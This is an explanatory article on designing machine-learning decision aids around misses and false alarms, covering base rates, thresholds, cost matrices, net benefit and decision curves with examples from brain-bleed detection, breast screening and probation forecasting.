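# Designing machine-learning decision aids around error types and error costs

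## Error types, base rates and what accuracy leaves out

A machine-learning decision aid gives a flag, a score or a recommendation to the person deciding a case. Hospitals use such aids to mark scans that may show a bleed, airports to mark bags that may hold a weapon, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. All of them make two kinds of error: misses, where a case has the condition but gets no flag, and false alarms, where a case is flagged but lacks the condition. The two rarely do equal harm. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, note that people working in airport security and medical image analysis tolerate false alarms to avoid misses. In severe weather forecasting both errors do harm, because people may ignore a warning after too many false ones. A designer therefore has to choose a balance between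 the two errors as well as try to reduce both.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most aids compute a score for each case, often an estimated probability that the condition is present, and flag every case that scores above a threshold. The ADNEX model, for instance, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied it with a threshold of 10% to data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours (true positives) and left 20 unflagged (misses, or false negatives). It flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours (false alarms, or false positives) and left 296 unflagged (true negatives).

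Four rates follow from these counts.

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the aid flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the aid leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Prevalence, also known as the base rate, is the share of all cases that have the condition: 434 of 894, or 49%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition: 414 of 578, or 72%.

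Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right given a case's true status, which nobody knows when the flag appears. The surgeon who sees the flag can use positive predictive value, the proportion of flagged cases that are truly positive. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider predictive values more relevant in the clinic.

### A worked example with a rare condition

Nearly half of the women in the ADNEX data had cancer, but in screening work most bags, scans and transactions are harmless. For example, an aid with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each might screen 1,000 cases with a prevalence of 2%.

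| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid flags the case | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Aid stays silent | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The aid catches 18 of the 20 cases that matter and misses 2. It also raises 98 false alarms, so only 18 of its 116 flags, about 15.5%, are right. An error rate of 10% sounds small, but here it applies to 980 cases without the condition and only 20 with it. In general,

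positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

At a prevalence of 50% the same aid would be right in 90% of its flags.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, does not show this. The aid gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right, so it is 90% accurate. A rule that never flags anything gets 980 right, so it is 98% accurate even though it misses all 20 cases that should be flagged.

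Real data can produce the same reversal. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, tested a commercial aid on 844 consecutive head scans from emergency patients in Denmark. Two senior neuroradiologists found bleeding inside the skull in 63 of them (7.5%). The aid caught 55 of these, missed 8 and raised 203 false alarms, so 21.3% of its flags were right. A first-year radiology resident, reading the same scans without seeing the aid's output, caught 60 and raised 72 false alarms. From the study's counts, the aid was 75.0% accurate and the resident 91.1%. Never reporting a bleed would have been more accurate than either, at 92.5%, despite missing all 63.

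The positive predictive value in that hospital was low because few scans showed a bleed and because the aid's specificity was below the figure in its regulatory clearance. The clearance for this version listed a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%. With those figures, about 94% of flags would be right in a sample where 52% of scans show a bleed, as in two earlier validation studies of the product. At the hospital's prevalence of 7.5%, about 56% would be right, which is within the range of 49.6% to 60.8% that a meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, gives for unselected emergency patients. The rest of the fall, from 56% to 21%, came almost entirely from specificity, which was only 74% on these scans. The aid often flagged thickened membranes or calcium deposits as blood, and Antulov and colleagues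 suspect that the patients' age (the median was 67) made such findings common. Their study covers one site, one resident and a version of the product that the maker has since replaced with one that has better reported figures.

Textbooks usually treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test and assume that only the predictive values change with prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does the same but notes that population and study design can change sensitivity and specificity in practice. The Danish scans suggest that this caveat deserves more weight than it usually gets. A designer needs local measurements of sensitivity and specificity as well as the local prevalence.

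### Moving the threshold

The two 90% figures in the worked example apply at only one threshold. To estimate the rates at other thresholds, suppose that the scores of cases with the condition and the scores of cases without it follow two bell curves of equal width. This is a common assumption in signal detection theory, which models how an observer tells a signal from background noise. The curves overlap, so some cases without the condition score higher than some cases with it, and no threshold classifies every case correctly. Given that both rates are 90% at one threshold, the assumption determines them at every other threshold. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 cases, rounded to whole cases.

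| Threshold | False-alarm rate (1 − specificity) | Sensitivity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1% | 59% | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% | 98.2% |
| High | 5% | 82% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% | 94.7% |
| Middle | 10% | 90% | 18 | 2 | 98 | 15.5% | 90.0% |
| Low | 18% | 95% | 19 | 1 | 176 | 10% | 82.3% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. Radar engineers developed it during the Second World War. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the aid flags nothing, rises steeply through the four points in the table, and flattens out towards the top right corner, where the aid flags everything. Random guessing would give a straight diagonal between the same corners.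 Changing the threshold only moves the aid along its curve. Reducing misses and false alarms at the same time takes a better model, one whose two bell curves overlap less and whose ROC curve bends closer to the top left corner.

The shape of the curve matters for design because the number of false alarms added for each extra case caught changes along it. Lowering the threshold from the highest in the table to the next one catches four more cases but adds 39 false alarms. Lowering it from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more case but adds 78. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each type of error, which the curve does not show.

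Single-number summaries have the same gap. The Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.77 at both the high threshold, which gives 4 misses and 49 false alarms, and the low threshold, which gives 1 miss and 176 false alarms. *Beyond accuracy* makes this point with two diagnostic tests that share an index of 0.75 but err in different directions. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. It is 0.965 for the aid in the example, whichever threshold the designer picks, and was 0.91 for ADNEX. Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUROC as a measure of how well a model ranks cases, even for rare conditions, but say that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but no woman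 would reach the 10% threshold.

Accuracy can even fall when a model improves. ADNEX underestimated the risk in the 894 women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities to match the observed frequencies more closely. Because this raised the estimates, sensitivity rose and specificity fell at the 10% threshold, as expected, and accuracy got worse. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas a 10% threshold makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is much worse.

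### Errors of the aid and errors of the team

All the counts above describe the aid alone. The outcome for the patient or passenger depends on the final decision, which the person makes after seeing the aid's output. A team error is an error in that final decision. The person may correct the aid's error, pass it on, or make an error that the aid did not make.

Suppose a reviewer goes through the 1,000 cases with the aid's flags (at the middle threshold) in view. She dismisses 90 of the 98 false alarms, but she also dismisses 3 of the 18 correct flags and finds neither of the 2 cases that the aid missed. Together, she and the aid end up with 8 false alarms and 5 misses, the aid's 2 and 3 of her own. Accuracy rises from the aid's 90% to 98.7%, while sensitivity drops from 90% to 75%. Someone who had tested only the aid would expect 2 misses. This invented example shows why Matzen and colleagues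 argue that an algorithm's performance on its own is not enough to determine whether it is good enough for a task.

A decision aid can improve or worsen people's decisions, and people don't always get the full benefit of an accurate one. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns prescribers of mistakes, in which correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, report that participants who were poor at spotting defective items themselves did worse with an accurate aid than if they had copied its output.

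### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

An aid with a threshold either flags a case or stays silent, and people respond differently to each. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a flag, from reliance, which is not checking for oneself when the aid is silent. A guard complies by opening every bag that the scanner marks, and relies on the scanner by waving the unmarked bags through without looking at the image. Both terms describe observable behaviour, and neither implies that the person trusts the aid. Compliance and reliance can also vary somewhat independently, so an evaluator has to measure them separately.

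Douer and Meyer treat the person and the aid as two imperfect detectors looking at the same case, where the person should use the aid's output to adjust how much evidence of her own she requires. In the worked example, a case has a 2% chance of having the condition before the aid runs. The chance rises to 15.5% with a flag and falls to about 0.2% (2 cases in 884) without one. A reviewer should therefore accept weaker evidence in a flagged case and require stronger evidence in an unflagged one, since applying the same standard to both would mean ignoring the aid. She should still expect to reject about five flags in six.

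Automation bias is excessive reliance on a decision aid. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* adopts for a study of hiring. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong flag or instruction that other available evidence contradicts, or that the person could have checked but did not. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not detect it.

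It is hard to show that an error happened because of the aid, as that last definition requires, since a person who overlooks an unmarked case might have overlooked it without any aid. Showing this takes an unaided comparison group, like the one in Skitka's *Automation* (1998), a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for the unaided students. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. But they responded correctly to more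 of the 100 events overall, 88.67 against 83.68. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still improve overall accuracy, at least among students in a simulation of a few of the tasks of flying. Whether the bias or the improvement matters more depends on how bad the added errors are.

Design therefore starts with the cost of each error. The designer uses these costs to set a threshold for the aid, then revises it based on how people respond to misses and false alarms. Next, the designer decides what the aid shows and when it shows nothing, and gives users a way to find out how their decisions turned out, including the errors that ordinary work never reveals. The last step before the aid goes into use is to test the person and the aid together.

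## Working out what each error costs

The cost ratio is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. With a ratio of 20, one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. Cost here includes money, time, and harm of any kind, such as pain or lost liberty.

### From consequences to a cost matrix

The designer starts by asking the organisation that will use the aid what happens after each kind of error, who bears the consequences, whether anyone can undo them and when someone will notice the error. If the aid and a radiologist both miss a brain bleed, the patient may go untreated until she gets worse, and the damage may be permanent. If the aid flags a bleed that isn't there, the radiologist may lose a few minutes checking the scan.

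In breast screening, a false alarm takes much longer to resolve. According to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, doctors had declared only 64% of women with a false alarm free of cancer after six months and about 90% after a year. The last of them waited two years. In British data, 2.3% of women with a false alarm had a lumpectomy, which is irreversible. *The WISDOM Study* reports that attendance at later screening falls by up to 37% after a single false alarm, so a false alarm now can lead to a missed cancer in a few years' time.

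The designer then enters the consequences in a cost matrix, which has one cell for each of the four outcomes. In this invented example for a scan-reading aid, the unit of cost is one needless second look at a scan.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Aid flags the case | 30 | 1 |
| Aid stays silent | 130 | 0 |

The top left cell is 30 because a patient whose bleed the aid catches still suffers some harm and still needs treatment. A miss therefore costs only the difference a flag would have made, which is 130 − 30 = 100. A false alarm costs 1 − 0 = 1, so the cost ratio is 100.

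People often skip this subtraction, and it matters most where acting on a flag prevents little harm. Wheeler's *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?* points out that prison cuts a person's chance of committing violence to practically zero, whereas police interventions cannot be that effective. If the response to a flag prevents one assault in five, a miss costs a fifth of an assault. People's own vigilance also lowers the cost of a miss. When radiologists find most of the bleeds that the aid leaves unmarked, the aid's average miss costs much less than an untreated bleed.

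Nobody knows these entries exactly, so the designer should state a range. Suppose the hospital's staff put the cost of an untreated bleed between 80 and 230, and the cost of a false alarm between 1 and 2. The lowest ratio is (80 − 30) ÷ 2 = 25 and the highest is (230 − 30) ÷ 1 = 200. Even a range this wide is useful if the best threshold is about the same across it.

### Differences within one type of error

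Assigning a single cost to every miss averages over very different cases. Missing a large, growing tumour can be fatal, while missing a lesion that would never have caused symptoms spares the patient an operation. *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells inside the milk ducts that mammograms can detect. Most of these lesions do not progress, but doctors treat nearly all of them because they cannot tell which ones will. An evaluator would count it as a success each time an aid flagged one.

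Tufts University's *Annual Mammography for 10 Years* (2020) gives approximate figures for 1,000 women who have a mammogram every year for ten years. The last two rows below can be calculated from the others.

| | Women in their 40s | 50s | 60s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False alarms | 600 | 580 | 465 |
| False alarms that led to a biopsy | 70 | 85 | 60 |
| Women treated with no evidence of benefit | up to 11 | up to 14 | up to 20 |
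| False alarms per death avoided | 600 | 290 | 155 |
| Needless biopsies per death avoided | 70 | 43 | 20 |

A cost ratio means little unless the designer says which events it compares. For example, counting only biopsies as false alarms gives a figure seven to nine times lower than counting every recall.

The harm from a false alarm also varies from person to person. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 Norwegian women who had received false positives 18 months after screening. Anxiety about breast cancer was reported by 29% of them, against 13% of women with a normal result. Most looked back on the false alarm as one minor stress among many, and 98% said they would attend another screening, but seven called it the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Later findings differ on how long the distress lasts. *Systematic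 review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites European studies that still found effects after three years and an American study in which the anxiety had gone within a year.

Where the differences are large, the designer can split the condition and weigh each part separately. The Pennsylvania parole board's aid, for example, forecasts an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or no arrest. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compares decisions made with and without the forecasts, since some arrived too late for the hearing. Among prisoners convicted of nonviolent offences whose forecasts were the most reliable, the board released 39% of those with a forecast of violence when it saw the forecast and 54% when it did not. A forecast of nonviolent crime made almost no difference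 (52% with the forecast, 51% without). The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that board members weighed the two kinds of re-arrest very differently, a distinction they could not have acted on with a single "will reoffend" flag.

### Staff time

When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, the final decision is right, so an evaluator who counts only team errors will record no cost. But she has spent time that she could have given to another patient. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) argues that developers have largely overlooked this cost. Advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts her, and resolving the contradiction takes her time. The paper compares such advice with having two radiologists read every scan, which improves accuracy but has not spread in the United States because of doubts about its cost-effectiveness.

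In the Danish head scans, dismissing the aid's 203 false alarms at three minutes each would take about ten hours. The resident missed three bleeds without the aid, so it could have helped find at most three more.

The three minutes are an assumption, and the best recent evidence on review time does not provide a better figure. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with a commercial aid for detecting brain bleeds. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only 10.8% agreed that the aid had shortened their reading time. About a third (33.8%) agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, and 35.4% thought that the aid made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift.

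Some of the harms they reported can't be measured as lost time. Frequent false alarms made 30.8% second-guess their own decisions, and 32.3% felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the aid. A few wrote that false alarms led to extra consultations with colleagues.

These are opinions from one organisation, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The questionnaire was not formally validated, and nobody measured reading times. The item about time also combines two judgements, how long the reviews take and how much the aid helps, so a designer cannot convert the 33.8% into minutes. The survey is good evidence that staff time belongs in the matrix, but each hospital has to time its own reviews to get the figure to enter.

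### Eliciting a ratio

The simplest method is to ask people how many false alarms they would accept for each case caught. Schwartz and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 800 American women and analysed the replies of 479 who had no history of breast cancer. For each life saved, 63% of the women would accept 500 or more false alarms, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the actual number of false alarms per life saved at 30 to 200. The 76 women who had undergone a biopsy after a false alarm answered in much the same way (71% and 39%), so lack of experience does not explain this tolerance.

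The figure of 500 false alarms is per life saved, so it should not go into the cost matrix of an aid that detects cancers, only some of which would have killed. If a programme detects ten cancers for each life it saves, 500 false alarms per life comes to 50 per cancer. The highest answers may not be exchange rates. A woman who accepts 10,000 false alarms per life would approve of screening that gave all of 10,000 women a false alarm and lengthened the life of one. Since 62% did not want to consider false alarms when deciding about screening, many probably meant that false alarms hardly matter to them.

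The answers also depend on what people know. Only 6% of the women surveyed had heard of ductal carcinoma in situ, but 60% wanted to take it into account after reading about it in the questionnaire. The women were wealthier and better educated than American women in general, and almost all were white.

Formal utility elicitation tries to measure how bad each outcome is on a common scale. In a standard gamble, for instance, a person states the highest risk of death she would accept to avoid living with a certain condition, and her answer places the condition between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). The cost of a false alarm is tiny on this scale, so a small error in measuring it greatly changes the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 0.2 and a false alarm 0.002, the ratio is 100. If respondents had put the false alarm at 0.001 or 0.003, the ratio would be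 200 or 67, and few people can answer questions about hypothetical illness that precisely.

Choice experiments avoid such small numbers by having people choose between whole packages of outcomes. The systematic review describes one with 1,018 European women, over 60% of whom would accept a 20% false-alarm rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or about seven false alarms per cancer. The Americans accepted far more false alarms, but per life saved rather than per cancer detected. The European women might also have accepted a worse trade, since the result shows only that most found this one acceptable.

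The remaining method is to work backwards from what decision-makers already do. In *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, Bushway (2013) estimates the cost ratio needed to justify using incarceration records in hiring. Wheeler does a similar calculation for a list of people ranked by their risk of violence. Reviewing the top 1,000 produces 30 correct flags and 970 false ones, so reviewing them instead of nobody makes sense only if a miss costs at least 32⅓ times as much as a false alarm.

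Inferring a cost ratio from past decisions assumes that the decision-makers knew the odds and intended the balance they struck. Laqueur and Copus (2024) studied parole decisions in New York and concluded that the board was refusing to release many people who posed little risk. If these refusals reflected the board's preferences, they would imply an enormous cost ratio. But the board may simply have misjudged the risk, in which case a designer who copied the ratio would build the mistake into the aid. A better use of past decisions is to show officials what ratio they imply and ask whether they stand by it.

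### Probation in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department chose a ratio explicitly, and its process is unusually well documented. Its officers each supervised 150 to 200 people, and in 2005 it asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to identify those most likely to kill. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the resulting model, which used the department's records to forecast who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. People the model flagged were eligible for a special unit whose officers had fewer than 20 cases each and could offer therapy and help with job skills.

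The department's officials considered a miss very serious. False alarms did not worry them much, because a false alarm mainly meant paying for extra services, which might do some good anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials settled on about 10 false alarms per miss. The researchers adjusted the model to roughly that ratio, and found that any ratio between 7 and 12 gave results the officials could accept.

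That procedure uses the ratio of error counts as the cost ratio, but the two are different. On the test data, the model flagged 2,340 people, 147 correctly and 2,193 wrongly, and missed 198. If a miss costs as much as ten false alarms, the model's errors cost 198 × 10 + 2,193 = 4,173, measured in false alarms. Flagging nobody would have meant 345 misses, at a cost of 3,450. By the officials' figure, then, the department would have done better without the model. Using the model is better than flagging nobody only if a miss costs more than about 15 false alarms (2,193 ÷ 147). The officials may well have believed that it does, or that extra services cost next to nothing, but the figure they gave does not justify the resulting threshold.

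The ratio changed again once the department started using forecasts for every new case in 2009. By then the high-risk group covered robbery, aggravated assault and sexual crimes as well as murder. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, report that an early model with a ratio of 10 put far more people in this group than the staff could supervise. The department could handle about 15% of its caseload at that level. After several rebuilds, the 2011 version made 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses on the data used to build it. Barnes and Hyatt give its cost ratio as 2.6, again by dividing false alarms by misses.

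The department seems to have arrived at 2.6 by looking for a high-risk group of a manageable size. Nobody had decided that a missed robbery or murder mattered less than before. One could defend a lower ratio because each false alarm takes a place that someone else needs, which does more harm when places are scarce, but that doesn't seem to have been the department's reason. A designer should record a staffing limit separately from the cost ratio, because hiring more officers would raise the limit without changing the harm a murder does.

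### Whether such harms can be traded, and who decides

Some people object to weighing these errors against each other at all. They may say that a needless biopsy and a death have no common unit, and neither do a year in prison and an assault. Others accept that one could compare such harms but think it wrong to trade one person's liberty for another's safety.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio between the two errors, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose that lowering a threshold would add five false alarms for each extra case caught, and that raising it would save three false alarms for each extra miss. Anyone who leaves the threshold in place treats a miss as three to five times as bad as a false alarm. Doing without an aid does not avoid this trade-off, since, as Berk and colleagues argue, officials who forecast by intuition also make both errors and leave no record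 of the rate.

This argument answers anyone who hopes to avoid the trade-off by not discussing it, but it does not show that the implied ratio is acceptable, or that a ratio captures everything that matters. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which makes a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. The Philadelphia officials took the reverse view, but the two are compatible because Blackstone was writing about punishment and the officials were considering extra services. Berk and colleagues concede that many people would find their false-alarm rate far too high for imposing any punishment. The Cato Institute likewise accepted the forecasts for directing supervision but called their use for extra punishment a misuse. This objection is about what a flag may be used for, so no choice of ratio can answer it. It mattered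 in practice in Philadelphia, where judges soon asked for the same forecasts to help them decide on bail, although a ratio worked out for offering services gives no guidance on keeping people in jail.

The reply also doesn't address who should choose. In breast screening, the same woman risks both errors, so she has a strong claim to decide for herself. But women's answers range from under 500 to over 10,000, so any single threshold a clinic sets for everyone will suit some of them badly. In parole, a false alarm harms the prisoner, while a miss harms a stranger. The officials who decide also have a stake, because the public blames them for a notorious miss but rarely notices when a harmless person stays in prison. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes how four killings by a parolee can push decision-makers towards more false alarms.

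*Forecasting Murderers* (Schneier, 2006) presents a press account of the Philadelphia model that leaves the public to decide how many false positives to accept. According to an essay on parole presented in *Parole Risk and Social Cost* (Blackman, 2011), even exact costs would not determine whether a risk is worth taking, and one remedy is to set targets for how many prisoners to release. Both proposals make the choice more open, but a majority that expects never to be on probation may readily accept false alarms about other people.

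A single cost ratio also doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on one group. About 65% of people on probation in Philadelphia were African American, and the model used race as a predictor. Berk and colleagues calculated that removing race would raise forecasting error by 2%, and thought citizens might reasonably accept this for the sake of legitimacy. Citizens could weigh that choice only because the researchers had published the figure. A designer can let people weigh the cost ratio in the same way by stating its range, who chose it and what a flag leads to.

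## Turning error costs into a decision threshold

With a cost ratio and a probability, a designer can work out whether an aid should flag a case. Suppose that a case has probability p of having the condition. If the aid stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss, since silence is an error only when the condition is present. If the aid flags the case, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

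(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss,

and solving for p gives the threshold

t = C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. With a cost ratio of R, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + R).

| Cost ratio (miss to false alarm) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 49 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50% | 33.3% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The 50% threshold that many programs use by default is right only if the two errors cost the same. If missing a harmful case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag a case that has a 98% chance of being harmless.

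This formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a full cost matrix and picks whichever classification has the lowest expected cost. With all four entries, the threshold becomes

t = (C_FA − C_TN) ÷ [(C_FA − C_TN) + (C_miss − C_TP)],

where C_TN and C_TP are the costs of a true negative and a true positive. In the invented matrix for the scan-reading aid, these differences were 1 and 100, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or just under 1%. Both differences have to be positive. If a miss cost less than a correct flag, for example, staying silent would be better whatever the patient's condition, and there would be nothing for a threshold to decide.

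*Decision curve analysis revisited* reaches the same result in terms of gains. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease times the profit from treating a person who has it exceeds the probability of no disease times the loss from treating a person without it. The profit is the harm that treatment averts, C_miss − C_TP.

### What the ratio does and does not fix

Of the cases that score exactly 10%, one in ten has the condition. Lowering a 10% threshold slightly would therefore add nine false alarms for each extra case caught, which breaks even if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The cost ratio determines this trade-off only for cases near the threshold. The ratio of total false alarms to total misses also depends on how common the condition is and how well the aid separates cases with the condition from those without it.

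Van Calster and colleagues describe ADNEX's 10% threshold as accepting up to nine false alarms per true positive. At that threshold, the model produced only 0.4 false alarms per true positive (164 false alarms and 414 true positives), because most of the women it flagged had risks far above 10%.

In the earlier 1,000-case example, the ratio of false alarms to misses can differ substantially from the cost ratio. If the scores follow the two bell curves, the best threshold at a cost ratio of 9 produces about 25 false alarms and 5 misses, or five false alarms per miss. At a cost ratio of 99, the best threshold produces about 154 false alarms and slightly more than one miss, or nearly 130 false alarms per miss. Economists can confuse the two ratios, as Philadelphia's probation department did. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) states that a model should produce 99 times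 as many false alarms as misses when a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

Marginal comparisons also reveal the cost ratios implied by other ways of setting a threshold. A hospital might require 95% sensitivity so that it finds at least 95% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for this reasonable-sounding requirement, because the threshold needed to meet it depends on specificity and prevalence. In the 1,000-case example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% catches one more case and adds 78 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 78 times as harmful as a false alarm. Maximising the Youden index amounts to setting the threshold equal to the prevalence. This values a miss at 49 false alarms when prevalence is 2% but at only one when it is 50%, even if the harm from each error is the same in both settings.

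### Net benefit

Once an aid has a threshold, the designer needs to know whether using it is better than doing without it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, looked for a measure that took clinical consequences into account, as accuracy does not, but needed no data beyond the set used to test the model. Their measure is net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t),

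where n is the number of cases. The weight t ÷ (1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the cost of a miss, or 1 ÷ R. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives an equivalent form that needs only rates: sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t ÷ (1 − t).

Suppose the maker of the aid in the 1,000-case example has fixed its setting, so it always catches 18 cases and raises 98 false alarms. At a cost ratio of 49, its net benefit is 0.018 − 0.098 ÷ 49 = 0.016, which is as good as catching 16 cases with no false alarms. The alternatives are to flag nothing, which always has a net benefit of zero, and to flag everything, which catches all 20 cases and raises 980 false alarms.

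| Cost ratio | Threshold | Net benefit of the aid | Flagging everything | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.0170 | 0.0101 | 0 |
| 49 | 2% | 0.0160 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.0071 | −0.0889 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | −0.0065 | −0.2250 | 0 |

At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, the hospital or airport would do better with no aid, because the fixed threshold is too low for an organisation that minds false alarms that much. At the highest threshold in the earlier table, the same model catches 12 cases with 10 false alarms, which would give a net benefit of 0.0095 at the same costs.

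*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces these comparisons to two checks. An aid is better than flagging nothing only if its positive predictive value exceeds the threshold. It is better than flagging everything only if the share of unflagged cases that have the condition is below the threshold. In the example, 15.5% of flagged cases have the condition, so the aid is worth using at a cost ratio of 9 to 1 (a 10% threshold) but not at 4 to 1 (a 20% threshold). Only 0.2% of unflagged cases have the condition, so flagging everything would be better only if a miss cost more than 441 times as much as a false alarm.

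The second check is easy to forget when misses are very costly. The commercial aid in the Danish study of head scans missed 8 bleeds among the 586 scans it left unflagged, or 1.4%. With the invented cost ratio of 100, the threshold is about 1%, so a hospital using this aid to choose scans for a second look would do better to give every scan one.

These calculations treat each flag as the final decision. When a person reviews the flags, the costs change and so may the best threshold.

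### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose. The plot includes two reference lines. The line for flagging nothing is flat at zero. The line for flagging everything starts at the prevalence when the threshold is zero and falls as the threshold rises, crossing zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A useful aid has a curve above both lines.

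For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, or cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. The model's net benefit was higher than both reference lines throughout this range. Clinicians who disagree about the threshold can therefore still agree that the model is worth using.

The gain was also modest for a model with an AUROC of 0.91. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for advanced surgery on everyone, calculated from the study's counts. The difference is equivalent to catching about 14 more malignant tumours per 1,000 women with no extra false alarms. Nearly half of these women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already a reasonable policy for anyone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

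Decision curves can also settle a choice between two models. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models that estimate a man's risk of prostate cancer before a biopsy. One ranked patients better (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61), but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. AUROC and calibration therefore favor different models, whereas net benefit combines the two measures at the thresholds that matter to patients.

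The range of thresholds has to come from the consequences of the action. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* reports net benefit at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% for a model that predicts bleeding after tonsil removal. The study uses these values because they are above the usual rate of bleeding (0.8% to 3.5%) and below the point at which it would be unreasonable not to act. Starting above the usual rate assumes that current practice is right not to intervene on everyone. That may be true for a drug with side effects, but one of the responses the study considers is closer monitoring. If an unnecessary spell of monitoring is a fiftieth as bad as a missed bleed, the threshold should be about 2%, which is below the range tested.

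Net benefit measured on a sample also varies by chance. Hoessly recommends putting confidence bands around the decision curve and plotting positive predictive value beside it. At high thresholds, all decision curves shrink towards zero and become hard to tell apart, but a plot of positive predictive value still shows how far that value is above or below the threshold.

### Poor calibration

The rule compares the threshold with a probability, so it works only if the aid's scores are accurate probabilities. If 20% of the cases that score 10% have the condition, a designer who sets the threshold at 10% is unknowingly treating a missed case as 4 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 9 times.

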